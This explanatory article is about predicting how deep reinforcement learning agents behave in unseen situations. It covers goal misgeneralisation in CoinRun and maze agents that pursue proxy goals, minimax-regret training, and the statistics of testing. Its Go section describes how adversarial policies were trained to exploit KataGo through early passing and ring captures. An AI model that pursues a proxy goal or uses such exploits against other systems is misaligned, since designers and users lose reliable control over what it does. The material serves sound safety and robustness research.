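# Interpreting the internals of deep reinforcement learning agents to predict their behaviour in unseen situations

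## What a deep reinforcement learning agent computes, and what an unseen situation is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act so as to collect reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent's decisions come from a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers so that the agent collects more reward. The method has produced agents that play video games and board games and control simulated robots, and companies now use it as part of training large language models. Training produces a network that works in the situations it was trained on, but no explanation of how it works. Interpretability research tries to provide that explanation by examining the numbers inside the network. A good explanation should let someone predict what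 the agent will do in a situation absent from its training.

### Observation, action, reward

Time in these systems runs in steps. At each step the agent receives an observation (in a video game, the current frame) and picks an action, and the environment answers with a reward, a single number that is usually zero, and with the next observation. A run from start to finish is an episode. The sum of its rewards is the return, and most training methods discount it, so that later reward counts for less. From step $t$ onward the discounted return is

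$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies slightly below 1. The games described below normally use $\gamma = 0.999$. At that setting a reward of 10 counts as about 9.5 if it lies 50 steps ahead and about 6.1 if it lies 500 steps ahead, so there is a mild pressure to hurry.

The network turns each observation into two outputs. The first is the policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each available action $a$ in the current state $s$. The agent samples its next action from these probabilities. The second is the value function $V(s)$, which estimates the discounted sum of future rewards. In a game whose only reward is a fixed bonus for finishing, the value is in effect the estimated chance of finishing, discounted for the time it will take.

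Most of the agents in this literature learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO lets the current policy play for a while and then asks of each action whether things went better or worse than the value function had estimated. For a single step the difference is $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$: the reward received, plus the discounted estimate afterwards, minus the estimate before. Adding up these differences over the following steps, with shrinking weights, gives the advantage $\hat{A}_t$ of the action. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative one less so, but only within limits. If $\rho_t$ is the new probability of the action divided by the old one, PPO maximises the average of

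$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, if a jump had probability 0.10 and turned out well, raising its probability above 0.12 in that round does not increase the clipped objective any further. A squared-error term also pulls the value estimates toward the returns the agent obtained. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still starts from the clipped objective and the learned value function.

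After training, the agent uses only the policy to choose actions, not the value function. In many game-playing agents, the policy and value function share layers, so a quantity that a researcher finds in those layers may be used to estimate value and have little effect on what the agent does next.

### One frame through the network

A frame from CoinRun, a simple platform game, is 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives 12,288 numbers. Suppose that its first layer has 16 filters, each covering a patch of 7 by 7 pixels. A filter is a set of 147 weights, one for each colour value in the patch. The network multiplies the colour values by the weights, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero to get one activation. It slides the filter across the frame to produce a grid of activations, called a channel, with high values where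 the patch resembles the pattern in the weights and zeros elsewhere. Each filter produces one channel, so this layer produces 16.

The next layer processes the sixteen channels in the same way that the first layer processed the three colours. Pooling steps between layers shrink the grids, so an activation deeper in the network depends on a larger part of the frame. The grids keep their layout, so a strong activation near the right edge of a channel still corresponds to something near the right edge of the screen. Finally, the network flattens the grids into a list, passes it through a few layers in which every output depends on every input, and outputs one number for the value and one score per action. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities.

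The weights stay fixed after training, but the network computes new activations for every frame. A network of this kind without memory always gives the same action probabilities for the same frame. In principle, then, the weights already determine the probabilities for every possible frame, but nobody can work them out by inspecting the weights. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a maze-solving network with 3.5 million parameters in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). At one point about halfway through, that network computes 128 channels of 16 by 16, or 32,768 activations, for each frame.

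### CoinRun and the cheese maze

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues designed the game CoinRun to measure how well agents handle levels they have not seen (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). The character starts at the far left of a level, and the only reward is a single coin at the far right. In between are saws, chasms and enemies that pace back and forth, and touching any of them is fatal. An episode ends when the character reaches the coin, dies or has taken 1,000 steps. A competent player needs between 50 and 500 steps. A program generates each level from a number called the seed, which fixes the terrain and obstacles, so researchers can produce as many levels as they like and keep some back for testing.

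CoinRun later became one of sixteen games in Procgen, a benchmark that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues described in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The Procgen version leaves out two small squares in the corner of the frame that showed the character's speed in the 2018 game. This makes it considerably harder, which affects comparisons between agents.

Another Procgen game is Maze. The player, a mouse, moves up, down, left or right through a maze to a piece of cheese. Mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares and contain no loops, so exactly one shortest path joins any two squares. In the standard game the cheese can lie anywhere. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the agents that matter most for interpretability on an altered game that confined the cheese to a region in the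 top right. They trained fifteen networks, each with a different size of region, from 1 by 1 squares to 15 by 15. Most later work concerns the network with the 5 by 5 region. The mouse starts at the bottom left. When a researcher puts the cheese outside the training region, many mazes have a decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner diverge.

### What counts as unseen

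The mildest kind of unseen situation is a new level from the same generator that made the training levels. Researchers usually measure how well agents handle such levels by the generalisation gap, which is the average score on training levels minus the average score on unseen levels from the same distribution. Cobbe and colleagues found that, with one type of network, agents trained on 100 CoinRun levels scored 99.39 on those levels and 66.58 on new ones, a gap of almost 33 points. With 16,000 training levels, the scores were 98.04 and 97.77, a gap of 0.27 points.

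A closed gap is evidence only about levels that the generator can produce. If someone changes the generator to put the coin in the middle of the level, or the cheese in the bottom right of the maze, the new levels come from a different distribution (they are "out of distribution"), even though each object in them is familiar. Training on more of the original levels would not have helped. In the coin game, for example, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "run to the right" earn the same reward in every training level.

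An unseen situation can also be a state that the agent's own policy would not lead it into. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a split into training and test sets is misleading in reinforcement learning, because the agent's behaviour determines what data it gathers. They classified states by which policies can reach them. On-policy states are those that the trained agent reaches, with more than some small probability, by following its policy from the start. Off-policy states are those that the trained agent rarely or never reaches but some other policy can. Unreachable states are valid game states that no policy can reach from the start. In their small grid example, the agent has to move right at every step, so the upper left corner is unreachable, although the agent could reach the goal from there.

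For each class they set two conditions: the agent's estimate of future reward should be close to the reward it then receives, and that reward should be close to the best possible. Testers can produce off-policy states by forcing a few random actions, letting a human play the opening, or dropping the agent into the middle of another agent's game. Producing unreachable states requires changing the game itself. Witty and colleagues did this in Amidar, an Atari game in which the player earns points for tracing line segments on a board. They filled in one segment in advance, and the agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude, even though the change left it, if anything, nearer to completing the level.

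These kinds overlap. The agent cannot move the coin in ordinary CoinRun, so under this scheme a level with the coin in the middle is both an unreachable state and a draw from a changed distribution. Off-policy states are a separate concern because they occur within ordinary levels, where one unlucky action can take the agent off its usual route.

### Losing competence and keeping the wrong goal

An agent can score poorly on an unseen case because it has lost its skill and gets stuck or falls into a chasm. It can also score poorly because its skill is intact but directed at something other than what the designer wanted, which Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralisation. In their definition, an agent trained on a reward $R$ (the intended objective) scores poorly on $R$ in a new environment because it continues to act capably while appearing to optimise a different reward $R'$ (the behavioural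 objective). They produced the effect in both CoinRun and the maze, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the CoinRun case. A proxy goal is a goal, such as "run right", that earns about as much reward as the intended one in training but favours different behaviour elsewhere.

The paper proposes a test for "appearing to optimise" that compares the probability of the agent's path $\tau$ through the environment under two hypotheses. Under the "agent" hypothesis, something is pursuing one of a set of possible goals, and $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)$ averages over those goals. Under the "device" hypothesis, a fixed rule maps observations to actions without reference to a goal, and $p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$ averages over such rules. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward is low and $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)$ exceeds $p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$ on average. Langosco and colleagues checked the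 definition on paths they had constructed in a 20 by 20 grid. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading directly to the goal's former location were goal-directed, compared with 0.067 for paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route.

The paper acknowledges that the calculation becomes intractable in anything much larger than a grid, so in practice people judge by watching the agent, and success rates can mislead them. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin at the right-hand end still collected a displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent did so in 55.50%. The difference could easily come from better avoidance of monsters and lava. The trained agent also ran past coins, and it collected the others because they were in its way.

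Goal misgeneralisation is defined entirely in terms of behaviour. An agent can meet the definition even if nothing inside its network represents a goal, and whether anything does is a question for interpretability.

### Three grades of evidence

Claims about what is inside a network differ in strength, depending on what the researchers did. The weakest claim is that they can read some quantity from the activations. The standard tool is a probe, a small, usually linear model trained to recover the quantity, but researchers may also inspect the activations by eye or use a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned features). A stronger claim rests on an intervention, in which the researchers change the activations or weights and behaviour changes as expected. The strongest claim rests on a prediction, a forecast made beforehand from the internals that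 turns out to be correct on unseen cases.

In the cheese maze, Mini and colleagues found by inspection that 11 of the 128 channels halfway through the network track the cheese's position. But an agent can register where the cheese is and still walk to the corner, as this one often does. Even when a difference in activations is easy to interpret, manipulating it may not change behaviour as expected. The researchers ran the network on a maze with and without the cheese and took the difference in activations. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese. Adding it had no effect, although one would expect it to make the agent more likely to do so.

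Other interventions worked better. Setting one activation in one cheese-tracking channel to a high value often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze, even though there was no cheese there, so the channel influences where the agent goes. But this result is not enough to predict whether the unedited agent will go for the cheese or the corner in a new maze. The edited agent sometimes ignored the false location, just as the unedited agent sometimes ignores real cheese. Moving the actual cheese also redirected the mouse more reliably than any edit to the channels, which suggests that the network has other cheese-seeking machinery that the researchers had not found.

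A forecast based on a network's internals also has to be more accurate than one made without looking inside the network. Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 runs in mazes that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting that it will get the cheese would be right equally often. They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple classifier, using only three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. It was right 82.4% of the time on mazes not used for fitting.

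The right baseline depends on what the forecaster was allowed to observe. Someone who had watched the agent only in its training mazes would have seen it reach the cheese repeatedly, predicted the same for the new mazes, and scored 71.4%. Reaching 82.4% required thousands of runs with the cheese already moved, and that kind of evidence is missing when an agent enters a new situation. A method that examined the agent's internals and predicted 80% of mazes correctly would therefore help the first forecaster, but not one who already had those runs.

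## Why reward during training does not show how an agent will generalise

Researchers usually track training with a learning curve, which plots the agent's average return against the number of steps it has taken. A rising curve shows that the agent is getting better at the levels it plays, but it does not measure the agent's performance on levels outside the training distribution. Because it plots an average, the curve can also rise while the agent still fails every time on some rare levels within that distribution.

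### Different policies with the same score

Let $\Lambda(\theta)$ be the probability that training presents the level $\theta$, and let $J(\pi,\theta)$ be the average return of policy $\pi$ on that level. Training tries to maximise the average over levels:

$$J_\Lambda(\pi) = \sum_\theta \Lambda(\theta)\, J(\pi,\theta)$$

The scores of two policies therefore differ by

$$J_\Lambda(\pi_1) - J_\Lambda(\pi_2) = \sum_\theta \Lambda(\theta)\,\big[J(\pi_1,\theta) - J(\pi_2,\theta)\big]$$

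A level that never occurs in training has $\Lambda(\theta) = 0$ and contributes nothing to the sum. Two policies can therefore have the same training score even if one always solves that level and the other never does. Training on more levels adds terms to the sum, but it does not constrain performance on the levels that are still missing.

The same holds for states within a level, because a policy's score depends only on what it does in the states it reaches. If each of the 12,288 numbers in a CoinRun frame can take 256 values, the number of possible frames has more than 29,000 digits, and the agent sees at most 200 million of them in a training run of 200 million steps. Nearly all the unseen frames are noise that no game would display, but some show familiar objects in unfamiliar arrangements.

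This argument does not show that an agent will behave badly in unseen cases. A network's architecture and training method make some functions much easier to learn than others, and these tendencies, called inductive biases, are the reason agents can handle new levels at all. How an agent behaves in cases where training reward does not determine its behaviour depends on these biases. Nobody can yet calculate from the architecture and training method what an agent will do in a given new case, so finding out takes experiments.

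CoinRun gives the simplest example. Suppose the coin is worth 10 and always lies at the right-hand end. A policy that goes to the coin and one that goes to the right-hand end both earn 10 on every level. When the character approaches the end and touches the coin, the advantage of the last few moves is positive, so the PPO update makes those moves more probable in frames that contain both a coin and an end wall. The update does not depend on which of the two the network responded to.

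Now suppose that 1% of training levels have the coin somewhere else, and that the policy of going to the right-hand end earns nothing on those. The averages are

$$0.99 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 10 = 10 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.99 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 0 = 9.9$$

If the learning curve averages the latest 100 episodes, there is a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) that none of them separates the two policies. Averaging over more episodes removes that noise but leaves the variation between training runs, which can be as large as the 1-point gap between the two policies on a scale of 0 to 100. When Cobbe and colleagues repeated their CoinRun training five times with fresh sets of levels, the standard deviation of the training score was about 1 point for some training set sizes and much smaller for others. Their best agents also levelled off at about 98, and a curve that flattens there does not show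 whether the missing 2 points come from scattered failures or from one type of level that the agent always fails.

### More levels from the same generator

Cobbe and colleagues tested how many levels an agent has to train on before it can play new levels as well as the ones it trained on. They trained agents on eight fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and a ninth agent on an unlimited supply, of which it saw about 2 million. They trained every agent for 256 million steps and estimated each score from 10,000 episodes. They ran the experiment with two networks, a simple one with three layers of filters and a deeper one called IMPALA. The IMPALA network produced the gaps of 33 and 0.27 points described above.

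| Training levels | Three-layer network: training levels | Three-layer network: new levels | IMPALA: training levels | IMPALA: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 | 66.79 | 99.39 | 66.58 |
| 500 | 97.85 | 70.54 | 99.16 | 80.25 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 | 78.35 | 97.70 | 95.87 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 98.04 | 97.77 |
| Unlimited | 90.87 | 90.04 | 98.11 | 98.29 |

When trained on 16,000 levels rather than 100, the three-layer network scored about 10 points lower in training but more than 20 points higher on new levels. The agent with the best training score was the worst at new levels. The training score is not much help in comparing networks either. With 500 training levels, the two networks differed by 1.3 points in training and by almost 10 on new levels. In a later set of CoinRun agents, the training scores all exceeded 99%, while scores on new levels ranged from about 62% to 99%.

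The number of levels an agent needs to generalise also depends on the game. Cobbe and colleagues built a maze game in which the agent sees only the 9 by 9 patch of squares around it. After training on 8,000 mazes, agents scored 98.47 on those and 83.33 on new ones. The gap closed only at around 128,000 mazes. A developer who had learned from CoinRun that 16,000 levels are plenty would have used far too few mazes, and could not have told this from the training score at 16,000, which was 99.19.

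These results do show that agents can learn something more general than a list of memorised levels, at least for levels from the same generator.

### Small changes to a familiar game

Each game of Amidar starts from the same position and follows fixed rules, so a trained agent sees much the same states every time it plays. Witty and colleagues built their own copy of the game so that they could change the position of any piece and create states the original game could not produce. Their agents were deep Q-networks, which estimate the return of each possible action and take the action with the highest estimate.

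The off-policy tests began between 100 and 900 steps into a game, and some included 10 or 20 random actions. To create the unreachable states, the researchers removed up to four enemies, moved one enemy along its track, added a line segment, filled in up to four segments, or started the player in a random place.

The agent coped worst with filled segments and with new starting places. It mostly stood still and often lost without tracing a single segment. To check whether the modified boards were simply harder, the researchers trained fresh agents on each type. These agents earned 77% of the normal score with filled segments and 90% with random starting places, so good play was possible. With enemies removed, however, a fresh agent earned only 14%, so a low score in that condition is weak evidence of poor generalisation.

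The agent's own estimates of future reward did not indicate that it would play badly in the altered games. In the ordinary game, the errors in these estimates were small, some positive and some negative. In the altered games, the agent consistently overestimated, most of all where it earned least. The activations of its last layer were more informative. Witty and colleagues measured how far the activations for altered states lay from those for training states, and the agent played worse as this distance grew. This is an early case of activations carrying information about failure that the reward curve lacks, but it only compares types of alteration and does not show what the agent will do when it fails.

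Longer training raised the score in the ordinary game but slightly lowered it in the altered ones. An agent that began each training episode with 50 random actions, and so learned from more varied positions, scored almost twice as much as the standard agent on every type of altered board. Much of the fragility therefore came from training on a single starting position. The agents of Cobbe and colleagues trained on thousands of levels, so they should be less fragile in this way.

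### Full marks for the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, over six times as many levels as Cobbe and colleagues needed to close the generalisation gap, although in the harder Procgen version of the game. The levels varied in terrain, obstacles and length, but the coin was always at the end. When the coin was placed at random, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Training on varied levels had taught them to play, but it gave them no way to tell whether the reward came from getting the coin or from reaching the end.

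When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agents ran past it far less often, and higher percentages reduced the failure further. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that an agent trained with coins at varying positions in the last 20% of the level could collect coins placed anywhere. But the designer has to know that the coin's position is what needs to vary.

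Agents can learn a proxy goal even when it does not work perfectly in training. In the maze experiments, as the region where the cheese could appear grew, walking to the top-right corner stopped being a reliable way to reach it, but agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues called this somewhat surprising. They suggest that agents tend to learn proxies that depend on simpler features than the intended goal or that provide reward more often.

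In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random place, and then faced a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked its way. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the same preference in a simpler 5-by-5 maze with no dead ends. It also points out that random movement usually brings the agent to one of the objects before time runs out, so reaching an object is weak evidence of skill. Nothing in the training reward makes colour more correct than shape, so the same agent would count as a success if the designer had meant "yellow things".

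The proxy can also be a step on the way to the goal. In the keys-and-chests game, the agent walks through a maze collecting keys, and each chest it opens uses up one key and earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only show how many it is holding.

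Langosco and colleagues also compared the CoinRun network's two outputs, the policy and the value estimate. On 950 frames, with and without a visible coin, the value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Attribution maps, which mark the pixels that most affect the value estimate, highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. This suggests that the value function had learned to recognise the wall. If the policy had learned the same thing, the agent should stop at the wall, so the researchers tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and continued through it to the right every time, even though the value estimate typically peaked just before it.

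So the policy and the value function had learned different proxies, "move right" and "be at the wall". This disagreement did not lower the agent's reward in training, because the episode ended when the agent touched the coin beside the wall, before it had to decide what to do on the other side. A researcher who had read the agent's goal from its value function would have wrongly predicted all 114 times that it would stay at the wall.

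### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

The corrections above depended on someone knowing which feature to vary. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a training method that looks for the troublesome levels automatically. It uses regret, which is the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return that the policy gets:

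$$G(\pi,\theta) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi',\theta) - J(\pi,\theta)$$

Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed distribution of levels. Minimax regret training instead minimises the largest regret that an adversary can produce by choosing the levels:

$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda \sum_\theta \Lambda(\theta)\, G(\pi,\theta)$$

The paper's first theorem generalises the 10-against-9.9 example. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a level is called distinguishing if some policy that is perfect for the proxy goal does badly on the true one. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels that are distinguishing. On the rest, every policy that is perfect for the proxy is also perfect for the true goal. Real training does not find the exact best policy, so suppose it ends within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it could end on a policy that pursues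 the proxy goal perfectly and does badly on the true goal wherever distinguishing levels are common. This is because a policy that follows the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on distinguishing levels and nothing on the others, so it loses at most $\alpha$ on average. In the coin example, $\alpha$ is 0.01, so any training process that can stop at 99% of the best score could end with the wrong goal. The theorem does not show that it will, because that depends on inductive biases.

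According to the second theorem, a policy that is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible minimax regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any distribution of levels that the adversary could have chosen. If the policy can observe the whole level, some policy is optimal on every level, so the best possible minimax regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of this has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, and therefore on average over any distribution of levels. In the coin example, an adversary would choose only the 1% of levels where the coin is not at the end, on which the proxy has a regret of 10 out of 10.

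The guarantee holds only if training can produce the distinguishing levels and the reward is correct on them. It also assumes an ideal adversary, although the bound weakens gradually if the adversary is less than ideal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tested practical approximations of this adversary in three small grid worlds. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, which serves as the proxy. The third is a version of keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in the underlying distribution from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 and measured returns only on distinguishing levels.

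Agents given ordinary training learned the wrong goal in the corner maze and in keys and chests until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the dish maze, 1% was enough to prevent this, and Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% was enough in CoinRun. The required share therefore depends on the game, and a developer cannot look it up in advance.

The regret-based methods store levels with high estimated regret and train on them repeatedly. In the corner maze, all of them learned the right goal with a 1% share of distinguishing levels, and some did so with a smaller share. The most capable version, ACCEL, also edits stored levels to make similar ones. When the researchers gave it exact regrets, which they could calculate because the grids are small, it was robust in all three worlds at every non-zero share they tried.

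Exact regret can't be calculated in realistic tasks because nobody knows the best possible return. The practical substitute for that return is the best one the agent has achieved on the level so far. In keys and chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. An agent that gathers too many keys rarely gets a high return, so its best return stays low and its estimated regret is small. When the underlying distribution contained no distinguishing levels, the adversary could find them only if its edits could create them. Someone therefore still has to choose edits that can produce a wide enough range of levels to include those where the agent fails.

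### How much a clean test proves

Each of the failures described so far showed up once somebody tested for it. For many purposes, then, developers should test on more levels rather than rely on the training curve, and they can calculate how much evidence such tests provide.

If an agent fails on a fraction $p$ of levels, the chance that it passes $n$ independently drawn levels is $(1-p)^n$. For $n = 300$, this chance is 5% when $p = 0.00994$. So if an agent passes all 300 levels, we can be 95% confident that it fails on no more than about 1% of levels. In general, the upper limit on the failure rate after $n$ passes without a failure is roughly $3/n$. Showing that an agent fails on fewer than 1 level in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 levels without a failure, which is practical in a simple game but perhaps not with a physical robot.

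This confidence applies only to the distribution the test levels came from. New CoinRun levels from the original generator have the same correlation between coin and end wall, so an agent that ignores coins will pass 300 or 30,000 of them as easily as an agent that looks for coins. For the same reason, a generalisation gap of zero does not distinguish the two agents.

A modest change of distribution weakens the bound but does not remove it. If no level becomes more than $k$ times as likely in use as it was in testing, a failure rate of at most 1% in testing means at most $k$% in use. For example, if levels that made up 1% of the tests become 20 times as common, the bound rises from 1% to 20%. If the agent can meet a level in use that the tests could never have contained, no finite $k$ exists and the calculation gives no bound.

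In the example with 1% of displaced coins, a tester can easily overlook the failures that matter. A test of 300 levels has a 95% chance of including at least one displaced coin, and will include three on average. But an agent that otherwise completes 98% of levels will also die in about six of them, and a table of results records both kinds of failure the same way. The tester has to watch the recordings to notice that in some of them the agent ran past the coin unharmed.

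Testers can also widen the distribution by moving the coin, recolouring the walls or changing the number of keys, which is how Langosco and colleagues found their examples. Ten features with two settings each give 1,024 combinations. Testing 300 levels of each combination means running about 307,000 levels, which a fast simulator can handle. But these tests can miss failures that depend on a feature the testers did not vary.

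### Searching for failures in Go programs

A tester can train a second agent to find situations in which the first one fails, instead of listing features in advance. The best-known experiments of this kind use the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying the last empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its network has a policy and a value estimate, and KataGo uses a tree search to explore possible continuations before each move. The amount of search is measured in "visits", the number of positions KataGo examines per move.

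Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary to beat the Go program KataGo. Go seems hard to attack because an opponent can only make legal moves, and training by self-play should remove any weakness that is easy to exploit. They froze KataGo and trained the adversary in games against it, using only the adversary's own moves as training data so that it learned to beat KataGo rather than copy it. During its tree search, the adversary queried KataGo's network to predict the replies, but it could not see the weights. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones, because a beginner would lose every game to a strong version and learn little.

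The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer play. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

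The researchers repeated the attack on the defended program and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then captures it. It won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the defended program at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. Even at 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, it won 72% of 50 games against KataGo without the passing defence. Training the adversary took 14% as much compute as training KataGo. The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

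Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness. KataGo's record over ordinary games could not have revealed it, because ordinary opponents rarely create such rings. KataGo's value estimate also gave little warning, typically putting its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game and often dropping only one move before the capture.

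KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even at 32 visits. But after further training against such networks, the adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings but in a slightly different way.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether more extensive defences would hold. KataGo's team had meanwhile added more positions to its training data, including some from new attacks. Against the network of May 2024, a new adversary that builds larger rings won 56% of games at 65,536 visits. Another adversary beat the network of December 2023 in 91% of games at 512 visits without using a ring. It got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly when the rule against repeating a position would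 prevent it from recapturing. KataGo made this mistake even though one of the network's inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids.

The researchers also ran a nine-round arms race, alternately training the program against the latest adversary and the adversary against the improved program. With a moderate amount of search, the program usually learned to beat the adversary it had just trained against. But the last adversary still won 42% of games against the last version of the program at 65,536 visits. A new adversary, which had not played any of the intermediate versions, won 81% at 512 visits after training with less than 5% of the computation used to train the program. The defence helped more when the program searched further, and this adversary won only 4% at 4,096 visits. The rings that defeated the program differ in ways that seem minor to human players, who find them all about equally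 easy to deal with.

A last attempt replaced the network's architecture. KataGo's network builds its representation of the board from local patches, and its developer had suggested that it might judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With a lot of search, the program reached the level of top human players, but an adapted adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The weakness may therefore come from self-play, or from deep learning in general.

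Adversarial search can find failures that ordinary testing is very unlikely to find, and the game record confirms each one. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that no failures exist. In the arms race, several programs rarely lost to their latest adversaries, but the final adversary beat those programs too. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training. The bound of $3/n$ does not apply to such a search, because the adversary does not draw its games independently from a fixed distribution.

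### What knowledge of internals would have to add

Developers can test a network without a theory of how it works. Testing measures failure rates with a known margin of error, and searching for failures can find specific cases to train against, as KataGo's developers did.

Knowledge of the internals would be useful if it showed which of several equally rewarded goals the policy follows before any test had separated them. For the CoinRun agent, this means examining the network on ordinary levels, with the coin at the end, to find out whether the coin influences the choice of action. If it does not, the agent should run past a coin in the middle of a level. As the permeable wall example showed, the researcher has to trace the influence to the action and not just to the value estimate. Researchers can also try to predict which goal the policy follows from its training history, without examining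 the network.

Even an unreliable account of an agent's internals could be useful for choosing tests, because thinking of a test, such as moving the coin, is much harder than running it. If activations suggested that an agent distinguishes lines from gems only by their colour, a tester would know to vary the colour and could confirm or refute this in a few minutes.

Work on Go shows that predicting a failure from an agent's internals is far from routine. Wang and colleagues examined KataGo's internals after their attack had succeeded. They compared its activations on a position with a complete ring and on the same position with one stone changed to break the ring. The activations were similar up to layer 25 and differed strongly in a few channels of layer 26. Training against the attack had changed the same channels in a similar way, which suggests a link to the weakness. But the researchers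 knew which two positions to compare only because their attack had already exposed the weakness. To predict the failure, they would have had to discover from the network alone that KataGo misjudges rings.

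## What interpretability research on deep reinforcement learning has covered

The field of explainable reinforcement learning aims to make an agent's actions understandable to people, which is not quite the same as predicting them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and sorts them by what each method explains and how.

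| What the method explains | Works | Largest groups |
|---|---|---|
| The whole policy | 176 | Readable policies (88), readable descriptions of the environment (49), summaries of behaviour (29) |
| A single action | 90 | Importance of input features (54), expected outcomes (31) |
| A sequence of moves | 13 | Comparison with an alternative sequence (6) |

Some papers appear in more than one row, so the counts add up to 279. Of these entries, 63% concern whole policies, 32% single actions and 5% sequences.

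A readable policy is a set of rules, a decision tree or a short program that a person can follow. A summary of behaviour is often a few clips that an algorithm selects from the agent's games because the choice of action mattered most there. Methods based on expected outcomes show the reward the agent can expect. For example, an agent can learn a separate estimate for each kind of reward, so a user can see whether it took a detour to stay safe or to collect points.

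The survey has no category for work on the network's internals. The closest is a group of three works that visualise the activations of deep Q-networks trained on Atari games. They cluster similar activations and show which game situations fall into each cluster. Saulières lists other work on internals in different categories, including a study of a CoinRun agent's hidden layers under saliency maps and two methods that convert recurrent networks into finite state machines under readable policies. Because this work is spread across categories, the survey does not show what share of the field examines internals.

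Saulières also reviewed how researchers evaluate their methods. Of the 238 papers he places squarely within the field, 55 compare their explanations with those of another method, and 55 include a user study. People in a user study may find an explanation helpful even if it is wrong.

### How a saliency map is made

An attribution map, also called a saliency map, marks the parts of a frame that most affect an output of the network. Saulières lists 32 papers that use such maps on reinforcement learning agents. In 15, the map comes from an attention module, usually built into the network. In 10, it comes from altering the frame and observing the output, and in 7, from gradients.

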